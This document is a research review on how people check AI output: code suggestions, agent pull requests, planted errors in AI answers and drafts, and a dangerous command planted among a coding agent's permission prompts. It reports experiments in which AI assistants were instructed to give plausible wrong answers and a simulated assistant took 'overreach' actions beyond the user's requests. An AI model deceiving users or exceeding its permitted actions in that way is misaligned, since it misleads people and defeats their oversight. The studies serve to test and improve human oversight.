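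Participants had practical reasons to accept suggestions before checking them. Copilot displayed suggestions in plain grey, and the coloured highlighting that programmers use to read code appeared only after they accepted. Copilot also sometimes offered code one line at a time. If a line used a function that Copilot had not written yet, the participant had to accept several lines before they could judge any of them. A programmer also has to put a suggestion in the file before running it as a test.

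This makes the time between display and acceptance a poor measure of checking. For deferred suggestions, that time averaged 3.25 seconds. When the researchers added verification after acceptance, the average rose to 15.21 seconds, so the shorter measure left out almost four-fifths of the total. Participants also returned to 19% of the suggestions they had verified before accepting, which raised the average for all suggestions in that category from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

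Dismissals are also hard to interpret. Participants accepted only 7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing new code and 11% of those that appeared while they were writing an instruction for Copilot. They probably ignored many of the others and kept typing. Treating every dismissal of correct code as a false alarm would therefore include suggestions that participants had never judged.

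The 22.4% figure is an estimate for a small group of 21 participants, 11 of whom had never used Copilot. The tasks took about 12 minutes on average, and the labels depended on what participants remembered of their own thoughts. The figure can include thinking about what a suggestion does or whether it is wanted, as well as whether it is right. It leaves out some checking, because running and debugging code had a separate label.

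Mozannar and colleagues suggest replacing acceptance rate with the share of accepted suggestions that survive for, say, ten minutes. This would exclude code that people accept only to read and then delete. Like acceptance rate, this measure would not distinguish checked code from unchecked code, because a correct function stays the same whether the programmer tests it or never reads it. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, about half of accepted suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes, but the telemetry cannot show how many of them anyone had checked.

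### Review time in real projects

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 developers doing their normal work on open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They analysed 84 of those hours, after excluding faulty recordings and cases where developers broke the rules or misreported their time.

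On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes the AI generated in their editor. Three-quarters of them reported reading every line of AI code, though this cannot be confirmed from screen recordings. All of them reported having to modify the AI's code.

The 9% doesn't show that these developers checked less carefully than the programmers at Microsoft, because METR counted testing and debugging separately, so the figure excludes time spent checking AI code by running it. METR's tasks were also much longer, at about two hours, and were in projects averaging over a million lines of code, where developers had plenty to do besides reading AI output. However, the 9% would be lower if METR had counted editing the AI's code separately, as Mozannar and colleagues did.

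This trial is best known for finding that AI made the developers 19% slower in early 2025. In an update, METR (2026) says AI had probably become more helpful by early 2026, but that its newer data give an unreliable estimate of the effect. One reason is that some developers now run several agents at once and do unrelated work while they wait, so they find it hard to report how long they spent on any one task. It would be just as hard for them to report how much of that time they spent checking.

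### When an agent writes the whole change

A developer gives a coding agent a task, and the agent edits the files. It then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone can merge into the project or close. The developer may approve some of the agent's commands but doesn't accept the code line by line. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and industry reports, cites the payments company Stripe, whose agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code.

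Researchers have replaced acceptance with measures of the whole pull request. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) records whether someone merged the pull request or closed it unmerged, and how long the decision took. A merge is even weaker evidence of checking than pressing tab to accept a suggestion, because it can cover hundreds of lines in a dozen files, and the reviewer may have read all of them or only the description.

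Edits also become harder to attribute. If a reviewer finds an error and the agent corrects it on request, the reviewer's comment is the only sign that a person caught it. In other cases, people change the code themselves. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributed to agents. Both an agent and a person had made substantive changes in 22% of them, and a person had made all the substantive changes in another 6%.

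Comments and formal reviews are a repository's most direct evidence of checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts them for 33,596 pull requests by agents, and also compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. The table gives these counts as shares of all pull requests.

| | By agents, all repositories | By agents, shared repositories | By people, shared repositories |
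|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In repositories that contain pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed agents' work about as often as they reviewed each other's (second and third columns). This suggests that much of the low review rate for agents' work in the first column comes from where agents are used.

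The content of the comments differed, however. In those repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting failure, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues put most of the remaining comments in a single category of human review, which includes detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). A recorded review may therefore involve no inspection, and a developer can also read every line of a pull request and merge it without comment.

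Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen toward the figure for people's pull requests, about 14%. However, they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. These findings could both be true if more people began reviewing agents' work while each of them became less thorough.

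Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests receive either more or less independent review than people's, depending only on whether the developer who gave the agent the task counts as an independent reviewer. In 40% of agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. They didn't write the code, so their reading could count as an independent review. But they also chose the task and may want it finished, so it could count as an author checking their own work.

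Counting comments has also produced conflicting results. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than people did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. Part of the confusion comes from AI tools, which wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues examined. Even when people write the comments, extra rounds may mean that they were checking closely or that the code needed more repair.

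Some checks do not appear in the repository or the agent's log. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use an agent to analyse tissue images. Four of the biologists inspected their data or results in a separate image viewer.

### How long agent-written code survives

Repositories let researchers measure persistence over months instead of minutes. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code from the day they were merged until a later commit changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. They separated supervised assistants, such as Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, from Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous software engineer. The rate of change was 24.1% of lines for the supervised assistants, 34.5% for people and 38.0% for Devin.

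These percentages give every pull request equal weight. The researchers show why this matters with an imaginary project that has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and each of the others adds ten lines that nobody touches. In this project, 91% of the lines have changed, but the average across pull requests is 1%. When the researchers counted every line in their real data equally, Devin's figure fell from 38.0% to 23.6%, below the 30.1% for people.

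Other studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same team analysed its data in 88 ways to test how much of this disagreement comes from method. Code from supervised assistants lasted longer than people's code in more of these analyses than chance would produce. For Devin, the result depended on the method. When the 22 analyses that compared code across projects treated every line as independent, 15 found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's. But lines in the same project often change together, and after allowing for this, only three analyses found a difference, no more than chance would produce.

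How long AI-written code survives is weak evidence of whether anyone checked it. A line may survive because someone verified it or because nobody has opened the file since, and it may change because the project needed a new feature. *Will It Survive?* found that only about 36% of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 33% for people's code.

Bug fixes are more informative, because they suggest that the original review missed something. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 repositories for about a year. Agent-written lines changed at about the same overall rate as human-written lines, but their rate of change from bug fixes and other corrections was 46% higher. Rahman and colleagues caution in their later paper that this kind of result depends on how researchers classify the purpose of each commit.

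Xia and Miller also looked for features of a project that predict how much maintenance its agents' code will need. The strongest predictor was the share of changes merged without review. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with about 6% more maintenance. Review may have caught errors that would otherwise have needed fixing later, but the projects that skipped it may also have been less careful in other ways. Projects with weaker tests tended to need more maintenance too, although that relationship was not statistically significant.

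## Planted errors in AI answers and drafts

An experiment with planted errors can show how many errors a reviewer missed, which a record of merged code rarely does. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 American adults 15 AI answers each, about 30% of them wrong, and compared how three kinds of evidence affected how well people caught the wrong ones.

### Checking with an article, passages or an AI statement

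The answers came from three popular articles about protecting threatened animals. For each article, an AI system had filled in five fields, such as the location of the study and its main finding. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. One group of 54 could open the whole article as a PDF. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm had matched most closely to the answer. A third group saw a language model's statement about whether the article supported the answer.

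| | Whole article | Three passages | AI statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Detection rate | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| False alarm rate | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the acceptance and accuracy figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People who saw the AI statement caught far fewer errors than the other two groups, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. The AI-statement group rejected hardly any right answers, and because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one, this offset most of the accuracy lost to missed errors. Participants' average confidence was also similar, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group.

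The experiment measured how well people check when they look at the evidence, not whether they look. Irons and colleagues excluded an article from a participant's results if the participant had not opened the PDF, or had opened the passages or statements for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced any participant who met this condition on two or more articles. Participants also knew their job was to find wrong answers, while most people using a chatbot do not have that goal in mind.

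The AI statement was also less neutral than its description. Participants read that it came from a different AI that would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate." For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why the answer was wrong. The researchers kept those statements, which may account for many of the errors that this group caught. The result is good evidence that a one-sided explanation is harmful, but much weaker evidence about an AI that is asked to look for mistakes.

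The algorithm searched for passages that resembled the answer, so three passages might not cover everything in a long answer. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject answers they couldn't fully confirm, which would explain the higher false alarm rate.

### Separating the ability to spot errors from the tendency to reject

People can raise their detection rate just by rejecting more answers. Signal detection theory separates the tendency to reject answers from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It assumes that every answer arouses some suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but some right answers arouse more than some wrong ones. The reader rejects any answer that arouses suspicion above a threshold.

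Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and for right ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, positive when the reader is reluctant to reject and negative when the reader rejects readily. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, which in the terms used here are:

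*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The table applies the formulas to three invented readers.

| Invented reader | Detection rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Correct judgements if 30% of answers are wrong |
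|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 60% |
| B | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 74% |
| C | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |

Readers A and B are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A catches more errors than B only because A rejects more answers overall, including half of the right ones. A researcher who looked only at detection rates would rank A and C equally.

The formulas give a *d′* of about 2.0 for the whole article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the AI statement in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The criterion varies much more, at 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively. These figures suggest that the AI statement mainly made people more willing to accept answers and had little effect on how well they distinguished good answers from bad.

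That conclusion is tentative, because the figures come from group averages and *d′* is unstable when false alarms are rare. If the AI-statement group had wrongly rejected 1% of right answers instead of 2%, its *d′* would be 2.1. The measures also don't show why people made these errors. If the statements endorsed nearly every right answer and about 60% of the wrong ones, a participant who simply followed them would produce the same *d′* and *c* as the group.

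Other experiments have found that an AI's advice can move a threshold without changing accuracy. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those who had no AI. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The signal was the theme, not an AI error, so the experiment shows a change in how people judged the puzzle, not in how readily they rejected the AI. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, people took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. A polite tone was associated with modestly better sensitivity to the errors and with a different threshold. A single accuracy score would have merged these two effects.

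### Returning to the video after a wrong answer

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested people who had not been asked to look for errors. Their 917 participants answered three questions in each of three rounds, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible disaster. The answers were in short videos (under a minute) or longer ones (one to five minutes). Some participants had only the videos, while others could also question an AI assistant and use either source as much or as little as they liked.

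For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, but in the third the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers. It did so more than 90% of the time. The software logged what people watched, and the researchers counted the relevant passage as watched if a person had seen more than half of it.

| Share of questions | Short videos | Long videos |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the assistant, then watched the relevant passage: helpful assistant | 7.9% | 9.9% |
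| Asked the assistant, then watched the relevant passage: deceiving assistant | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Answered without watching the relevant passage: deceiving assistant | 45% | 60% |

People therefore went back to the video more often when the assistant was wrong, by about 8 percentage points for short videos and 4 for long ones. These increases are a better sign of suspicion than the totals, because some people went back even when the assistant was right. In the third round, people with a helpful assistant finished 15% sooner than those with no AI on short videos and 37% sooner on long ones. People with the deceiving assistant finished no sooner than those with no AI on short videos and 24% sooner on long ones. Møller and colleagues think some participants became suspicious and spent the extra time verifying.

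Most did not. When the assistant was deceiving them, participants who answered without watching the relevant passage were right only about 20% of the time. People with no AI who skipped the relevant passage of a long video got about half the questions right, so the false answers were worse than no assistant. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5.

Participants who did watch the passage lost much less, scoring 9 points below the no-AI group on short videos and 5 points below it on long ones. This comparison can't show how much going back to the video helped, because participants chose whether to watch, and the figures include those who watched before consulting the assistant or never consulted it.

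### Building a planted-error test

A planted error should look like the correct output around it. To produce wrong answers, Irons and colleagues reused the prompt that had produced the right ones and added an instruction to make the answers "plausible but incorrect". One researcher then edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in format and detail. For a study in Scotland, the wrong answer gave the location as Alberta, Canada. Where the article reported that feeding predators had cut nest losses from 53% to 22%, the wrong answer described a 35% rise in breeding success. Without this matching, participants might have picked out the wrong answers by their style.

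Researchers can also vary the kind of error. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) corrupts text by swapping one name or thing for another, leaving out something crucial, reversing an operator or inverting cause and effect. A language model then rates how hard each error would be for a general reader to spot. Testing the errors on a separate group of people would give a more reliable estimate. *FLAWS* (2025), which tests AI models on scientific papers, warns that fixed types of error cover only some possible mistakes and may have little to do with a paper's argument. Each of its own errors undermines one of the paper's main claims. The kind of error matters in tests of people too, because missing a wrong date is less serious than missing a conclusion that the evidence contradicts.

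A test also needs correct items, matched to the wrong ones in subject and length, to measure the false alarm rate. It also needs enough errors per person. With 15 answers and 30% wrong, each participant sees four or five errors, so catching one more raises that person's detection rate by 20 to 25 percentage points. If someone catches every error, their detection rate is 100% and its *z* is infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, use a common correction that replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of wrong items. With four errors, a perfect score becomes 87.5%. A test this short can compare groups but gives only a rough estimate for one person.

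The order of the errors also matters. In the video study, nearly all of the wrong answers came in the last round. Møller and colleagues did this to imitate an assistant that people have learned to trust. But someone who notices the first wrong answer may distrust the next two, so three catches by that person are closer to one independent observation than to three. Scattering the errors at random makes the items more independent, but it also warns people early that the AI makes mistakes.

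#### Scoring partial corrections

Irons and colleagues asked only for a tick or a cross. Drafts need a more detailed score, as in the 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians edited AI-drafted patient messages containing errors. For example, if a draft tells a patient that a high test result is normal, the doctor may respond in several ways.

| What the doctor does | Noticed the error? | Is the message now right? |
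|---|---|---|
| Writes that the result is high | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a note to check the result | Probably | Not yet |
| Deletes the sentence | Unclear: the doctor may only have wanted a shorter message | No longer wrong, but the patient does not learn the result |
| Replaces it with a different mistake | Probably | No |
| Improves the wording but keeps "normal" | No | No |

Researchers should settle these cases before they see the data, and it helps to record whether people notice an error separately from whether they repair it. The study of corrupted text makes a similar distinction between telling an AI model only that an answer is wrong, telling it what is wrong, and giving it the right answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recommends recording attempts to verify separately from successes. For example, a doctor who opens the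 test result but still sends the message has attempted a check and failed.

As with code, the amount of editing is a poor substitute for such scoring. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing AI drafts. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Instructing the AI to revise a draft took doctors less effort than editing it directly, but introduced errors, so a scorer has to look for new mistakes as well as the planted ones.

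#### Debriefing

A planted error that nobody catches can do harm outside the test. According to *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, this is why software for handling patients' messages needs an isolated environment for early testing. Participants' own beliefs also need correcting. Møller and colleagues ended their study by telling participants that the assistant might have given false information. A list of the false answers with their corrections would work better, because people may not remember which facts came from the AI. In the two experiments on choosing a medicine in *When Hallucinations Travel*, people who saw more severe AI falsehoods became more confused about where their information had come from.

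### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

A test in which 30% of answers are wrong may overestimate the share of errors people would catch if only 2% were wrong. The evidence comes mainly from visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the task as simulated baggage screening. Researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

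Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, so they became much more reluctant to report a target. Their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller experiments tended to report larger effects. Rarity can also change how people search. In the experiments reported in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, participants answered "absent" faster and looked at fewer objects when targets were rare.

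Some reluctance to reject is reasonable when errors are rare. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best threshold depends on sensitivity, on how common the signal is and on what each kind of mistake costs. For a reader checking AI answers, the best criterion is:

*c* = (1/*d′*) × ln[(share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

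Suppose the invented reader C has a *d′* of 2, and that missing an error is as harmful as raising a false alarm. When 30% of answers are wrong, C makes the most correct judgements with a criterion of 0.42, which catches 72% of errors. When 3% are wrong, the best criterion is 1.74, which catches only 23%, even though C's ability is the same. But the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If missing an error were about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, C should keep the criterion at 0.42 even when only 3% of answers are wrong. Someone checking a medication dose makes a serious mistake if they let their criterion rise as errors become rarer.

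Many natural errors are rare enough for this to matter. In Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's summaries, the cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of claims. By contrast, 30% of answers contained errors in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, as did half of those in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues. Detection rates in these experiments are probably higher than in everyday use, and false alarm rates may be too. Sensitivity should carry over better, since it barely changed with prevalence in visual search.

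The effect may be weaker for AI text because it was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, and people who check AI drafts seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer whose AI system rarely makes mistakes might therefore start to flag harmless wording. An experiment that varied only the share of wrong answers could show which pattern applies.

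At an error rate of 2%, each person in such an experiment would have to judge 500 answers to see ten errors. The Berlin researchers avoided this by giving each operator only one or two false diagnoses and measuring detection across the group.

The same problem affects official tests. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts a checklist of procedures with tests of whether overseers detect wrong outputs. The tests are better evidence, but an overseer who passes a test containing many errors may still miss a rare error at work.

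When employers plant errors in everyday work, they make errors more common, which may change how staff check. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets later but also increased false alarms. The bursts seem to have made people more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

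### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The AI system that Irons and colleagues used answered all 15 questions correctly, so every error in their experiment was artificial. This may have made the errors easier to catch, because they concerned facts that the AI had extracted without trouble. AI systems probably fail more often on obscure or ambiguous material, which people also find hard to check. Taib and colleagues used cancers that an AI had actually missed, and breast-screening readers using the AI caught only 39% of them. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the cancers that the AI missed were also difficult for readers, and artificial errors might not reproduce that difficulty.

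Natural errors also take forms that a researcher might not think to plant. An analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), suggests that doctors may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing a reply themselves. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A missing question is harder to plant convincingly than a wrong number, and probably harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, notes that finding an omission means recognising something that isn't there.

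A test overestimates how many errors people catch in practice if the planted errors are easier to see than natural ones, and underestimates it if they are harder. In the second case, people may also look careless for missing mistakes that an AI would rarely make. Comparisons between two designs may not hold either, though researchers often hope they will. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy for short answers, such as a location. For lists and summaries, however, people with the AI statement were less accurate than those with the whole article. A test that planted only wrong locations would have missed this loss of accuracy, which is the main danger of the AI statement.

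A serious-looking error is not necessarily easier to catch. *When Hallucinations Travel* found that stronger falsehoods had more influence on people's reasoning about which medicine to choose. People who saw them evaluated them less critically and relied less on the original evidence.

Researchers can narrow the gap by collecting real errors first and planting them in similar proportions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 AI-drafted notes for wrongly included material, omissions, fabrications and bias, and rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. Such a collection could supply errors and their relative frequency, but it would lack any errors the physicians overlooked. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) has the same limitation because it collects human mistakes from newspapers' published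 corrections, which include only mistakes that somebody noticed. A test made from either source would therefore tend to leave out the errors that are hardest to see.

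## A dangerous command planted among an AI agent's permission prompts

Researchers can plant harmful actions as well as wrong answers. A coding agent often asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the person supervising it can approve or refuse. Anthropic's August 2026 post about its coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's permission prompts. Only 143 refused it, a detection rate of 13.6%.

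### What the testers saw and what an approval means

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

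The standard error of the 13.6% is √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053), or about 1.06 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part, and not for differences between testers in a trial and developers at work, which could be much larger.

Approving the command does not prove that a tester overlooked it. Some testers may have approved it without reading it, and others may have read it without understanding what it would do. Still others may have understood it and approved it anyway, because wiping a disposable test environment would not harm them. Anthropic does not report questioning testers afterwards, as the Berlin researchers did to distinguish between reasons like these.

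### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had already described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term covers both ordinary fatigue, which comes from time spent working, and habit, which forms as pressing "approve" becomes automatic after dozens of harmless prompts. A break should relieve the fatigue but might do little to change the habit.

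The fall could also have happened without any tester becoming less careful. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who reads every prompt works more slowly and may finish a session before reaching the fiftieth prompt. Suppose careful readers catch the command half the time and everyone else always approves it. If careful readers make up 34% of the people who see it early and 10% of those who see it late, the detection rates will be 17% and 5%.

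Placing the command at random, in sessions with the same number of prompts, would rule this out. Anthropic does not say how it chose the position, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts when the command appeared. With 100 such testers, 5% would be five people, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%, and the fall would be clear. With 40, it would be two people, and the interval would reach 17%.

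Code review provides better evidence that individuals change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared 400 people's earlier and later reviews of pull requests by AI agents over seven months in 2025. The average reviewer's approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code. Their approval rate for human-written pull requests did not rise. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If the agents improved, reviewers may have been right to approve more of their work. The reviews also took place over months, so the result may not apply to people answering permission prompts for one afternoon.

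A browser game more closely resembles a single session. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The game's developer grouped the runs by how many commands the player had completed, so that fast players were not compared with slow ones. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats toward the end. Because runs averaged only about ten decisions and the rise came near the end of both short and long runs, hurrying as time ran out explains the rise better than the number of prompts does.

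A better test for coding agents would place the dangerous command at a random position and give half of the testers a rest shortly before it. If the rested testers caught the command more often than the others, fatigue would be the more likely cause of the misses.

### Stakes, false alarms and the change to the product

Keeping the purpose from the testers was sensible, because a warning about dangerous commands would have made them look for them during the coding session. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made testers more careful, but it could also have led them to assume that the organisers had made everything safe.

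Anthropic's testers were probably less careful because they weren't working on projects of their own. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. How closely these practitioners examined an agent's work depended partly on the importance of the task and the consequences of the action, both of which were slight for Anthropic's testers. Time pressure also mattered, and a developer with a deadline may face more of it than a paid tester. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate for real work, but the testers had little at stake, which is a strong reason to suspect it is too low.

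Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate (how often they refused safe commands), although each of them must have answered many ordinary prompts. Without it, we can't tell from the 13.6% whether they could distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic says users reject about 3% of permission prompts in normal use. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a safe one. Their weakness would then be more a strong readiness to approve than an inability to recognize danger.

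Anthropic used the experiment to help justify a change to its product. From 14 August, new sessions on several of its paid plans started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and the user no longer approves each one. This automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment (937 of 1,053), more than six times the share that the testers caught. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

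The gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the testers' figure were considerably biased. The experiment gives weaker support to another piece of Anthropic's advice, that people should still review changes to important production systems themselves. The testers had no such systems at stake, so we can't tell from their results whether people would be careful in that situation.

### Approving an assistant's extra actions

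People did far better in another experiment from the same month. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan calls these seven "overreach".

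The study compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model had let through eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and saw a prompt when their rule was "ask".

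| How permission worked | People | Overreach approved, of the prompts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decides on every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| AI model reviews actions and refers some to the participant | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Participant's own rules decide which actions need a prompt | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Yan registered the main comparisons in advance but describes the analysis of these approval rates as exploratory. The 66.8% calls for the most caution because people who strongly objected to a kind of action could set it to "never" and stop seeing prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to people who objected less. This selection doesn't explain the whole difference. When the count includes actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 148 of 245 overreach actions (60.4%) still went ahead in the group with rules. In the preregistered analysis,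 the share of overreach actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in this group than among people who decided on every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points.

The group that decided on every action is the most useful comparison with Anthropic's testers. Its detection rate was 59.7%, and it refused only about 6% of the necessary actions.

People can notice overreach and still approve it. The assistant's offer to call the airport and confirm a flight was overreach by the study's definition, and 30 of the 34 people approved it. Leaving out that call raises the group's detection rate to 68%. Someone could also read "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", notice that they hadn't asked for it, and decide that they wanted it. Yan had told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. People may therefore have noticed more overreach than they refused, which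 would make the contrast with Anthropic's testers even larger.

### Why the detection rates differ

The browser game also helps in comparing the experiments, as does *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| | Share of prompts that were bad | What the prompt showed | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused |
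|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | A command | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, deciding on every action | 39% | A plain-language sentence | 59.7% | About 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences spelled out | 50% | The restriction, linked history and combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% |
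| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | A command and a log | About two-thirds | Up to 59% for one command |

Session length explains little of the gap between Anthropic's testers and the people in Yan's study. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some testers saw more than 50. But even early in a session, testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, less than a third of the rate in Yan's study.

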